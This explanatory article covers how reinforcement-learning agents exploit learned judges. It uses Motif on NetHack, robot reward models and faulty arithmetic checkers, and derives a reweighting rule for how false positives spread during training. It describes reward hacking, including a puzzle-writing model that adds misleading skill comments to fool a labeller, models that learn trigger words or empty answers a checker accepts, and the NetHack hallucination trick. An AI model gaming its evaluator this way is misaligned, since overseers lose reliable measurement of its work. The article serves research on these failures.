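# How reinforcement-learning agents exploit what a language-model judge is shown

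## What does a language-model judge see when it scores an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workbench, and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action based on what it has observed so far. Over many attempts, training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

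In a game with a score, the score can supply the rewards. A robot at a kitchen drawer has no such score, so engineers write a formula by hand or people label every attempt. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence on human labour as a severe limit on reinforcement learning for real robots. Researchers increasingly use a language model to supply the rewards, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together. A model in this role is called a judge. It scores what the agent did, or compares two moments of play and picks the better one. In robotics alone, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods that use such pretrained models to evaluate behaviour.

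The judge receives only an observation of the environment, such as pixels from a camera, numbers from a sensor or text from a game screen. It does not have access to the true state, the full condition of the environment, which determines whether the agent did the task. Most environments of practical interest are partially observable, meaning that the observation does not reveal all of the true state.

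In a simulated task from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot must open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The simulator records the drawer's position, and a reward computed from that record is a ground-truth reward. The model that scores the robot receives only the instruction and eight video frames. Its score is a learned reward, as is any reward that comes from a judge or from a network trained to imitate one. If the robot pulls the upper drawer instead, it performs the right action on the wrong object, which Luo and colleagues call a wrong-object failure. A judge that rewards this failure has produced a false positive. If training then makes the robot do it more often, the agent is exploiting the judge, which most of the literature calls reward hacking.

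### From the dungeon to the policy

Between the true state and the agent's next update there are several hand-offs:

true state → observation → description → judge's label → reward model → policy update

The description is whatever the designer passes to the judge in place of the true state. Each arrow can lose or add information, as the method in *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates. The paper tested it on NetHack, a notoriously hard computer game in which a hero explores a dungeon that the program generates afresh for every game. The judge was Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but the method is still a clear example.

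The agent observes only part of NetHack's true state, which includes every level of the dungeon and everything in it. The screen shows a map, a few numbers such as the hero's remaining life, and, on about 10 to 20% of screens, a short text message. It doesn't show levels the hero hasn't visited. It can also show false information, such as displaying monsters as other creatures when the hero eats a hallucinogen.

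Motif turns each screen into a description for the judge by keeping only the message and dropping the map and the numbers. So the judge may see that a door opened but not that one more hit would kill the hero. If the screen has no message, the description is empty.

In the phase they call dataset annotation, Klissarov and colleagues used Llama 2 to label pairs of NetHack messages. They first recorded about ten million screens from an existing NetHack agent at different stages of its training, and drew 500,000 pairs from them. For each pair, Llama 2 received the message from each screen and a prompt asking it to write down what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and then choose the first, the second or neither. The default prompt also told it to prefer agents that raise the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. A small program searched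 the answer for a choice. If it found none, it prompted Llama 2 once more, and it discarded the pair if that failed too.

The method is meant to use what the judge already knows. A beginner at NetHack has to discover that opening doors is useful, while a model trained on internet text already has that idea from its training data. But the judge's mistakes about the game and the designer's wording of the prompt also affect its judgments.

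**Label to reward model.** Half a million answers are enough to learn from but far too few to train on directly. The software that trained the agents ran through roughly 20,000 frames a second, and nobody could query a 70-billion-parameter model at that rate. So in the second phase Klissarov and colleagues trained a small network, the reward model, to reproduce the judge's preferences cheaply. Training one model on another's labels in this way is distillation. The network assigns every observation $o$ a number $r(o)$, and the training assumes that these numbers predict the judge's choices as follows:

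$$P(o_1 \text{ preferred to } o_2) = \frac{\exp r(o_1)}{\exp r(o_1) + \exp r(o_2)}$$

The predicted chance that the judge prefers the first of two observations is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of both rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change the predictions. Training adjusts the rewards to make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible. When the judge chose neither, the pair counts as half a vote for each, which pulls the two rewards together.

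This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for turning comparisons into scores. Liang and colleagues note that these scores are meaningful only for ranking items like those in the training comparisons. An agent that reaches situations unlike any of the recorded ones still gets a score, but the network is extrapolating. Distillation also copies the judge's errors: if the judge consistently prefers the wrong message, a reward model that fits its labels well will prefer it too. Motif's reward model at least has the same input as its judge, the message alone. Many other systems train the reward model on raw images while the judge works from text, so the reward model's scores can diverge from the judge's preferences.

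In the third phase, an agent plays NetHack and learns from the frozen reward model's output, either alone or in a weighted sum with the game's own reward. Before the agent receives that output, Klissarov and colleagues set every reward below the median to zero, to suppress noise from an imperfect judge, and divide the rest by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A message that earns 1 on its first appearance earns 1/8 on its second and 1/27 on its third.

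Both changes are sensible, but both discard information. For example, the message that NetHack prints when the hero kicks a pet kitten has one of the lowest rewards in the reward model, consistent with the judge's labels. After the cut at the median, the agent gets no penalty for that message. Even so, an agent trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself.

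### Messages, captions and frames

Motif took its descriptions from the game. Other systems get theirs in other ways, and the source of a description determines who could get it wrong.

A judge can be shown messages that the environment itself produces. NetHack's programmers wrote these messages for human players. They come with the game, and the program that prints them has direct access to the game's true state. Errors can come from wording that may be ambiguous to anyone who does not know the game, and from game rules, such as hallucination, that mislead the player on purpose.

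Most environments print no messages, so a designer adds a captioner, a program or trained model that turns an observation into text. Klissarov and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Yuqing Du and others, that rewards an agent according to how similar the caption of its observation is to a written goal. Hand-written captioners fill in templates. For example, *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) computes distances in a simulator, produces sentences about whether the gripper has moved closer to the object, and uses them as training data for a judge. The programmer of such a captioner can introduce an error by forgetting a case or choosing a poor threshold.

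A trained captioner can introduce errors by inventing events or overlooking them. Lee and colleagues use a VLM as a captioner when preparing training data. It describes a video of a successful robot attempt, sampled at one frame per second. A text-only model then uses the description to write alternative instructions under which the same video would count as a failure or a partial success. Because this model doesn't receive the video, any mistake in the description carries over into the instructions. That is presumably one reason Lee and colleagues have a VLM check the finished examples against the frames.

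The designer can also skip the text and show rendered frames directly to a vision-language model. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) describes an early and very simple version. It used CLIP, a model that maps images and sentences into the same vector space, so that a picture lands near a sentence that fits it. The reward for a simulated humanoid was CLIP's similarity score between the rendered frame and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", so there was no reward model to train. The method worked for five of the eight poses tested, and failed completely for standing on one leg and for crossed arms.

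When the judge is shown frames, errors can come from the camera placement, the rendering code or the choice of how many frames to send. The judge can also introduce errors, since it has to interpret the frames as well as evaluate the agent. In a system with captions, a person could compare the caption with the video, but here there is no caption to check.

Judges of this type are now used to train physical robots. Lee and colleagues started with a robot arm whose policy already had some general skill, and used reinforcement learning to improve it on two tasks. The judge watched each attempt and scored it from 1 to 5. For comparison, they ran the same training with a person marking success or failure, and separately with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robots, as the judge.

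| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Each figure rests on 20 trials, so the gap between 80% and 90% is only two attempts and is weak evidence of a real difference. The difference between the two judges on the monkey task is harder to attribute to chance. In other work, Schroeder and colleagues trained robots from random movements, using a VLM's progress estimates as the only reward, and reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, most of them in simulation. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, refine simulated robots with a VLM. The VLM is too slow to score every step, so they query it every few steps and reuse the last reward in between.

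### False, incomplete or misread

A judge can reward something that did not happen for three reasons: the description it sees is false, the description is true but leaves out something that matters, or the description is true and sufficient but the judge misreads it. A better judge can correct a misreading, but it cannot recover a fact it was never given.

When the hero in NetHack hallucinates, the screen gives a false description of which monster is present. Trained captioners can also produce false descriptions. In one attempt that Lee and colleagues examined, the robot never grasped the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the attempt 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the same video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled back. Strictly speaking, this was a misreading, because the model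 had scored the frames and wrote the description only afterwards. If a designer had used the model as a captioner and passed its text to a second model for scoring, the error would have been a false description, and the second model could have judged that description without making a mistake of its own.

Incomplete descriptions are probably the most common of the three in robotics. Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots at work and had annotators mark whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. Over a third of the views did not, or did so only partly. The gripper may block the view of the cup, for example, or the camera may point the wrong way, though nothing in the video is false. A careful human would answer that they cannot tell. None of the 27 evaluators they tested, including general-purpose models from 2026, had a way to give that answer. When a view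 contained no evidence about the task, most of the models that compared frames in pairs still reported progress. At least one model, ProgressLM, can declare a question unanswerable, but they did not test it.

Motif's records include a comparison in which Llama 2 misread both of the NetHack messages it was shown. The first was "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." Llama 2 took the staircase as a chance to descend deeper into the dungeon, although the word "up" in the message was enough to show that it led the other way. The second was "It's solid stone." NetHack prints this when the hero walks into a wall, but Llama 2 took it to mean that the hero was standing on a stone floor. Klissarov and colleagues present the staircase answer as a sign of the model's foresight. Llama 2's choice of the first message is defensible because the only alternative was "It's solid stone",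 but the same mistake about the staircase could have produced a wrong label if the alternative had been better.

A judge that scores images can also misread them, even when they contain the relevant information. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to score agents on a classic exercise in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The standard rendering is a bare line drawing that clearly shows the car's position, but CLIP's scores were so erratic that no agent learned the task, because the drawing looked too little like the photographs CLIP was trained on. After the researchers added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, and adjusted the score with a second sentence describing the neutral scene, agents succeeded every time under most settings.

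It can be hard to tell whether a judge lacked information or misread what it was shown. Schroeder and colleagues list three errors that recur across all the visual judges they examined: missed brief events, unclear object positions in incomplete views, and partial credit for scenes that merely look close to the goal. The incomplete views are a case of missing information, and the partial credit is mostly misreading. A missed event could be either, depending on whether the frames shown to the judge included it. The same difficulty arises with an attempt that ended with the toy monkey held above the towel, which the Google model again scored 5 out of 5. Lee and colleagues say in one place that the monkey was obviously hovering, which would mean the judge misread the frame, but in another they call the final frame ambiguous, which would mean it did not contain the answer.

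## When does an error in the description become something the agent learns to produce?

A judge that gives 5 out of 5 to a toy monkey hovering above a towel has made a mistake. In a fixed collection of videos, the mistake doesn't make such failures more common, because the judge's scores don't change which videos are in the collection. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the failures, that rate will stay the same.

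In training, the agent's policy determines what reaches the judge. Each update makes highly scored behaviour more common, including behaviour that scored highly by mistake, so the judge receives more and more of the observations it gets wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues measured this in a very simple setting. They trained small language models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a program in place of the judge. They deliberately made the program accept wrong answers too if they were close enough to the right one. After about 50 training steps, the models' wrong answers had moved into the range that the unchanged program accepted, and it was accepting nearly all of them.

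So a judge's accuracy on fixed data can be a poor guide to how well it trains an agent. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, fine-tuned CLIP to recognise whether a player of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, had followed an instruction. On test recordings, about 98% of the rewards it gave were deserved. Agents trained with rewards from this model still did worse than agents trained without them. The instructions were probably part of the cause, because they didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks, but the researchers mainly blame false positives in situations unlike the recordings.

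### The reweighting rule

For one idealised form of training, a short calculation gives how much more common a wrongly rewarded behaviour becomes. Call one complete attempt at a task an execution, $\tau$. The initial policy $\pi_0$ produces it with probability $\pi_0(\tau)$, and it earns the learned reward $r(\tau)$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

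The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ over the new policy's executions. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. $\beta$ scales the penalty, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation.

To find the best policy, start with a candidate:

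$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all executions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(\tau) = \beta \log(\pi^*(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms with $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

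The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the candidate is the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain this result for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, though the result itself is older. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof for whole sequences of states, the case that matters for agents.

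The best policy produces the same executions as the initial policy, with each one's probability reweighted by exp(reward / β). Luo and colleagues used this rule to explain wrong-object failures, and it correctly predicted where those failures would increase in their robot experiments.

Under weak optimisation, when $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. If an outcome $c$ starts with a share $p_0(c)$ of executions and has mean reward $\bar r_c$, its new share is approximately

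$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward over all executions. The outcome grows exactly when its own mean is above the overall mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition to explain why chatbots trained on human preferences come to agree with users' false beliefs. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.)

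An error meets the condition if it scores higher than the average execution, even if the judge would score a real success higher still. That average is low when the policy still fails most of the time. As optimisation gets stronger, the average matters less, and the policy increasingly produces the outcomes with the highest scores.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of an agent's executions are real successes, which the judge scores at 0.9. Another 5% are false successes, failures whose description looks like a success, and they score 1.0. The other 85% are ordinary failures that score 0.1. The mean reward is 0.225, so both kinds of apparent success are far above it. The rule gives the following shares, rounded to whole per cent:

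| Strength of optimisation, 1/β | Real successes | False successes | Other failures | Mean learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 41% | 28% | 32% | 0.68 |
| 5.5 | 51% | 44% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 30 | 9% | 91% | 0% | 0.99 |

The percentages in the second row come from multiplying each starting share by its weight, then dividing by the total. At 1/β = 3, real successes get 0.10 × e^2.7 ≈ 1.49, false ones 0.05 × e^3 ≈ 1.00 and other failures 0.85 × e^0.3 ≈ 1.15, for a total of 3.64.

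At first, success and exploitation both increase as ordinary failures become less common. The success rate quadruples, so someone tracking only that rate would think training was going well. A ground-truth reward of 1 for real successes and 0 for everything else would have done much better at the same 1/β, with 69% real successes and under 2% false successes.

Real successes peak at about 51%, when the mean reward reaches 0.9, the score a real success receives. By then hardly any ordinary failures are left to replace, and further optimisation replaces real successes with false ones. At 1/β = 30 the agent succeeds less often than it did before training. The learned reward doesn't reveal this decline because it rises throughout. A single reading of the success rate doesn't reveal the problem either, since the rate is almost the same at 1/β = 3 and 1/β = 10, even though false successes double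 between the two.

Small changes to the scores change this result a lot. If the judge gives false successes only 0.5, they rise from 5% to about 8% before disappearing. If it gives them exactly 0.9, training cannot separate them from real ones, so the ratio of real to false successes stays at two to one and real successes level off at 67%.

A judge that catches most of the false successes may not be safe either. Suppose it scores nine in ten of them 0 and the tenth 1.0. Their mean reward is then 0.1, below the overall mean of 0.18, and gentle training makes them slightly rarer. But at 1/β = 30, the false successes that score 1.0 make up half of all executions. Shapira and colleagues note that rare cases with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of change in this way.

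Whether an outcome becomes more common also depends on which executions it can replace. The example assumes that the agent can trade any execution for any other. Suppose instead that it fails 85% of the time whatever it does, and that training can only change how the remaining 15% is split. Real and false successes can then replace only each other. Their joint mean reward is 0.93, and real successes average less than that, so they decline from the beginning, to about 9% at 1/β = 3. One of the robot tasks that Luo and colleagues tested was close to this, because the initial policy chose between two cubes by their position. In general, an outcome becomes more common under weak optimisation when its mean reward exceeds that of the executions it can replace.

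The rule describes an ideal end point that common training algorithms only approximate. It also redistributes probability only among executions that the initial policy already produces, whereas real training can create new behaviour. Luo and colleagues therefore treat it as a first-order description when training adjusts the whole network.

### Which errors can an agent exploit?

An agent exploits an error if its policy can reach the situation in which the error occurs, if the same behaviour triggers the error again, and if doing so earns more reward than the alternatives. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers in language-model training and similarly concluded that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The studies are mostly about mathematics and code, and 44 of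 the 46 that trained a policy used Qwen models. However, they have an exact ground truth that is easy to obtain, which robot experiments rarely have.

An error that the agent cannot influence is only noise. For example, a camera might sometimes drop frames, whatever the robot does. Suppose such random errors make the judge reward a fraction $a$ of failures and deny reward to a fraction $b$ of successes. The average reward is then $1-b$ for a success and $a$ for a failure, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to $1-a-b$. With both rates at 20%, the gap is 0.6, which has the same effect in the reweighting rule as multiplying 1/β by 0.6. Success still receives more reward on average, so the agent learns the right behavior, but more slowly.

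Experiments mostly agree with the simple calculation. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, which the calculation doesn't explain.

A gripper that hides the cup from the camera is different, because the robot controls where its gripper goes. Whether the agent learns to produce such an error depends partly on how often its initial policy happens to produce it. If false successes in the worked example started at one execution in a million instead of 5%, they would still make up only 0.02% of executions at 1/β = 30. The outcome also depends on luck. In another study from the review, researchers trained a model against the same judge ten times with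 different random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, which the judge accepted.

The error must also occur reliably. A trick that earns a reward of 1.0 half the time and 0.1 otherwise averages 0.55, so strong optimisation will favour an honest success that earns 0.9. When Egashira and colleagues tested a flaw that occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

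They also tested a checker that accepts any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it, kept doing mostly correct arithmetic and stopped improving at 64% accuracy. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 86% with a faultless checker, according to figures quoted by Gupta and Joshi. Both flaws give the same reward for a single word, but the results differ because the behaviour that comes with the word can help or hurt the real task.

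Egashira and colleagues could largely explain the results across many such triggers by how often the trigger appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Triggers that went with bad answers led to collapse if they were frequent and usually faded if they were rare. Rare triggers that went with good answers could still spread, because the model learned them along with the correct behaviour.

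The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well training would go. Limiting the wrong answers it accepted to those on one side of the true value halved the accepted range, so it made strictly fewer mistakes. Yet training went worse, apparently because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate systematically. These flaws were deliberately added to the checker for a single arithmetic task, and a real judge may have several weaknesses that interact.

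### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

A judge can also fail to reward a real success, which is a false negative. In one attempt that Lee and colleagues examined, the robot pulled the drawer open, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 2 out of 5. They say that rewarding failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while under-rewarding successes weakens the learning signal.

In 2024 Huang and colleagues argued that false positives do more damage. They studied games in which the only built-in reward comes at a distant goal, and used a judge to reward the agent for following a written walkthrough along the way. Their argument treats the judge's reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much reward still lies ahead of the agent in state $s$. The estimate is pessimistic if, in every state,

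$$\max_a \left( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] \right) \ge h(s)$$

The left side looks one step ahead by adding the immediate reward for the best action $a$ to the estimate for the next state $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Pessimism means that this sum is never lower than the estimate for the current state. Suppose the true value of a state is 0.5, but a false positive raises its estimate to 0.8, while the estimates for all the following states are correct or too low. The left side is then at most 0.5, so one overestimate is enough to break the condition.

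The condition matters because of an earlier theorem by Ching-An Cheng and colleagues, which limits how far such an estimate can lead an agent away from the best possible result. The limit adds the underestimates along an ideal agent's path to the overestimates along the path of the agent in training. If the estimate is pessimistic, the second part is never positive and can be ignored. Otherwise the agent may move towards overestimated states, where it meets more overestimates, and the total has no simple upper limit.

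As in the reweighting rule, the agent's behaviour determines which errors count. But the argument does not fully prove that false positives are worse. A weaker guarantee doesn't show that the agent performs worse, and underestimates also do harm because they increase the first part.

To test the claim, Huang and colleagues built simulated judges with access to the game's true state, so that they could control the errors. One version failed to reward some percentage of the subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering the same percentage of the map. Agents did worse with the second version. The comparison is a little unfair, because the same percentage probably amounts to many more places on a map than subgoals on a short list.

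A further experiment avoids this problem by using the opening rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key before leaving through a door. All the agents in the table below received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and most also received rewards from a simulated judge.

| Simulated judge | Runs that learned to reach the exit | Learning score (higher is better) |
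|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.55 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.61 |
| Also gives small rewards near each target | 73% | 0.18 |
| Rewards later steps before earlier ones are complete | 17% | 0.05 |

Having no judge is equivalent to having one that gives only false negatives, and agents without a judge did far better than agents with either of the judges that gave false positives. One judge rewarded the agent for being near a target, and sometimes rewarded it for falling off a cliff if the fall passed close enough. The other ignored the order of the steps, so the agent kept walking towards the door without the key.

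However, the agents relied heavily on the exploration bonus. With neither the bonus nor a judge, every agent failed, and adding a perfect judge brought them all to the exit. False negatives can be very harmful when nothing else drives the agent towards the goal, but do little harm otherwise.

The CLIP-based judges produced similar behaviour, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* they too rewarded agents for falling off cliffs. Averaged over three games, agents with these judges scored 41% or 49% below an agent that received only an exploration bonus, depending on how the judge worked. An agent with neither a judge nor a bonus scored only 28% below. In *Montezuma's Revenge* alone, the gap for agents with judges was much smaller, at roughly 14% and 18%. These figures don't isolate the effect of false positives, because the judges also missed many real successes in Minigrid, a game of abstract shapes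 that accounts for much of the average gap.

Huang and colleagues warn that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards and needed long sequences of correct steps, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They accept that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore. Sparse rewards certainly make it easier to get stuck. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to open a door, using CLIP's similarity scores as a reward. The arm moved to where its gripper would have been after opening the door, never touched the handle, and never succeeded during training. In such a case, there are no real successes for the reweighting rule to make more common.

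The evidence for an asymmetry is weaker when errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which rewards came from unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, and the researchers set the two error rates separately. The best average reward was 0.896 with 5% false positives and 50% false negatives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. The researchers decline to conclude from such differences that one type of error is generally preferable, and each setting had essentially one random seed. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which false positives did somewhat more harm. The final score was 14.6 when false positives dominated, 16.0 when false negatives dominated, and 20.8 without errors.

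How training responds to an error that the agent can influence probably matters more. The agent learns to produce false positives, and it learns to avoid false negatives by finding another way to succeed. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. This can happen only if the judge accepts some form of success. If the judge rejects every correct answer in a whole subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject.

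## What can go wrong when the judge reads game messages?

A game's messages are usually true, since the program that prints them has access to the true state. The agent also can't edit them, which is a real protection. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ACES that lacked this protection. One language model wrote programming puzzles, and a second read the code and labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began to open its code with comments listing skills that the code didn't use, and the second copied those skills into its labels.

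An agent playing NetHack can influence when the game prints a message, although it can't write its own description for the judge. The message leaves out nearly everything else about the situation.

### True sentences without their context

NetHack uses one line of the screen for several purposes. According to *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a review of the software through which agents play the game, messages report what the player did, what happened within the hero's sight, and what the hero sensed in other ways, as in "You hear someone counting money." The same line also shows questions for the player, such as which item to throw. A judge that receives only this text sees achievements, incidental events and questions in the same format.

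Even when a message reports a real achievement, it omits most of what determines the achievement's value. "You kill the newt!" appears both when a beginner wins a first fight and when an experienced hero has stayed on the first level to kill easy prey. The second case matters because monsters never stop appearing. The same review notes that many agents trained to maximise the game score stay on easy levels and collect points from kills without getting any closer to winning. A judge that reads one message at a time has no basis for scoring such a kill lower than a beginner's.

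In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on Motif, wanted a separate reward for each of several skills, such as finding stairs down, finding stairs up, or trading with shopkeepers. In their first experiments, messages alone didn't give the judge enough context for this, so they added the dungeon level and the hero's experience level to the description. They also showed the judge how things had changed over 100 steps instead of a single moment.

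### What did Motif's reward model pay for?

Klissarov and colleagues ranked a held-out set of messages by the reward Motif's reward model gave them. With the default prompt, the top messages are mostly about things a player would hope for: doors opening, hidden passages, stairs down, dead monsters. A few of the top messages are odd, though, and other odd ones appear in the lists for three prompt variants that asked the judge to prefer collecting gold, descending or fighting.

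| Message | Where it ranked | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "The door opens." | Among the highest, default prompt | Whether the hero goes through |
| "It's a wall." | Among the highest, default prompt | Any sign of progress |
| "You hear the footsteps of a guard on patrol." | Among the highest, default prompt | That the agent did nothing to cause it |
| "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" | Among the highest, default prompt | Whether the hero eats it |
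| "In what direction?" | Largest rise, gold and descent prompts | Which command came before, and whether it achieved anything |
| "Really attack the little dog?" | Among the largest rises, combat prompt | Whether the agent answers yes |

Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to favour longer messages, which may explain some of the list, though not "It's a wall."

The last two rows need caution because, for the variant prompts, the researchers listed the messages that climbed furthest compared with a prompt that gave no hints about good play. "In what direction?" climbed furthest under two of the variants, but that doesn't show that it earned more than a real descent or a real pile of gold.

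NetHack displays "In what direction?" after the player presses the key for a command that needs one, such as opening a door, but before the player has achieved anything. Klissarov and colleagues interpret a reward for this message as foresight by the judge, since the message suggests a door and there may be gold behind it. Such a reward reaches the agent early, which makes learning much easier. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the general risk in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. In NetHack, getting the message is a means to opening a door, which is a means to exploring and eventually winning. The earlier in this chain a reward comes, the more easily an agent can collect it without completing the later steps.

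The paper didn't measure how often any agent triggered the question, so this account of how an agent might exploit it is inference. The agent could press the key for a directional command in an empty corridor, receive the reward when the question appears, and cancel. Cancelling normally takes no game time, so the hero would face no extra hunger or danger. If the reward were the same each time, repeating this would probably yield more reward than exploring.

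Motif's discount for repeated messages removes most of the gain from repetition. Even if a message repeats endlessly within one game, its total reward is only about 1.2 times the reward for its first appearance. But Motif counts messages separately if they differ by even one word, so a question about a sewer rat corpse and a question about a rothe corpse would each earn the full reward.

The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment without the discount, in which agents on the score task fell into endless loops. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the reward encouraged the agents to interact with armour and weapons, as a sensible player would, but none of their available actions let them do so.

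With the discount in place, there is little sign that agents mainly pursued worthless messages. They collected 106% more gold with the prompt that favoured gold and made 150% more kills with the one that favoured combat. The descent prompt produced only 17% more descents. Wasted effort could explain the smaller gain, but the paper doesn't establish the reason. Agents trained on the default reward also exploited a fault in the game's own score less often. The score awards points to an agent for killing its pet, and agents trained on the score alone did so 99.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for agents trained on Motif's reward alone, though the second figure has a very wide margin of error.

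### The oracle that was not there

The best-known failure in the Motif experiments, which didn't come from a badly rated message, arose in a task that requires the agent to reach the Oracle. NetHack places this character at random between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the task, calls it difficult because the agent must go down several staircases and often explore each level exhaustively.

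Klissarov and colleagues paid the agent 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing for getting closer. A reward that the environment supplies in this way is called extrinsic, and the one from Motif's reward model is called intrinsic. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone made no meaningful progress. Agents trained on a weighted sum of the two succeeded about 30% of the time. (Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, give 40%.)

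When the researchers looked at what these agents were doing, they found that they almost never went past the first level. The agents had learned this routine instead:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold turns up. This is a monster that can't move but, as NetHack Wiki's *Yellow mold* explains, may stun anyone who strikes it without killing it.
2. Kill the mold and immediately eat its corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate. According to NetHack Wiki's *Hallucination*, this lasts 200 turns, and every monster's appearance changes each time the screen updates.
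3. Find another monster and stay beside it without fighting back, even if it attacks.
4. Wait until the monster looks like the Oracle. The environment then declares the task complete.

One of Motif's lead authors later found that the last step works so often because the agent presses Enter, which changes the monster's appearance without any game time passing. The monster therefore never gets a turn to attack. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster. Assuming each is equally likely to appear, about 270 presses give an even chance of seeing the Oracle. If the appearance changed only once a turn, the hero would need about 137 turns next to a monster for a 30% chance, and a beginner's hero would rarely survive that.

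The environment's own success detector failed. It checks whether something next to the hero looks like the Oracle. The program also stores what is really standing there and whether the hero is hallucinating, but the detector uses neither fact. Llama 2 did not make this error, because it had finished labelling messages before these agents began to train and was never used to check whether they had reached the Oracle. The extrinsic reward depended on the observation rather than the true state, even though it looked like a ground-truth reward.

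*Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (2023), a post by Motif's researchers, calls this wireheading, which means that an agent interferes with the source of its reward instead of doing the task. Here the agent interferes with the hero's senses, and the detector relies on what the hero sees.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar flaw in Minecraft, where OpenAI trained agents to make tools. If a player clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without having been made. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that could already make basic items avoided the trick, apparently because a pickaxe would have earned more reward and can't be made with a fake crafting table. In the oracle task, however, a false success ends the game with full reward, so the agent never reaches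 a later stage where it would need the real Oracle.

### What did the language model contribute?

The language model's intrinsic reward made the shortcut reachable by training agents to survive for a long time and win fights, which they must do before they can eat a yellow mold. Agents trained on the game score rushed down the dungeon and died, while agents trained only on the intrinsic reward lived longer and killed more monsters.

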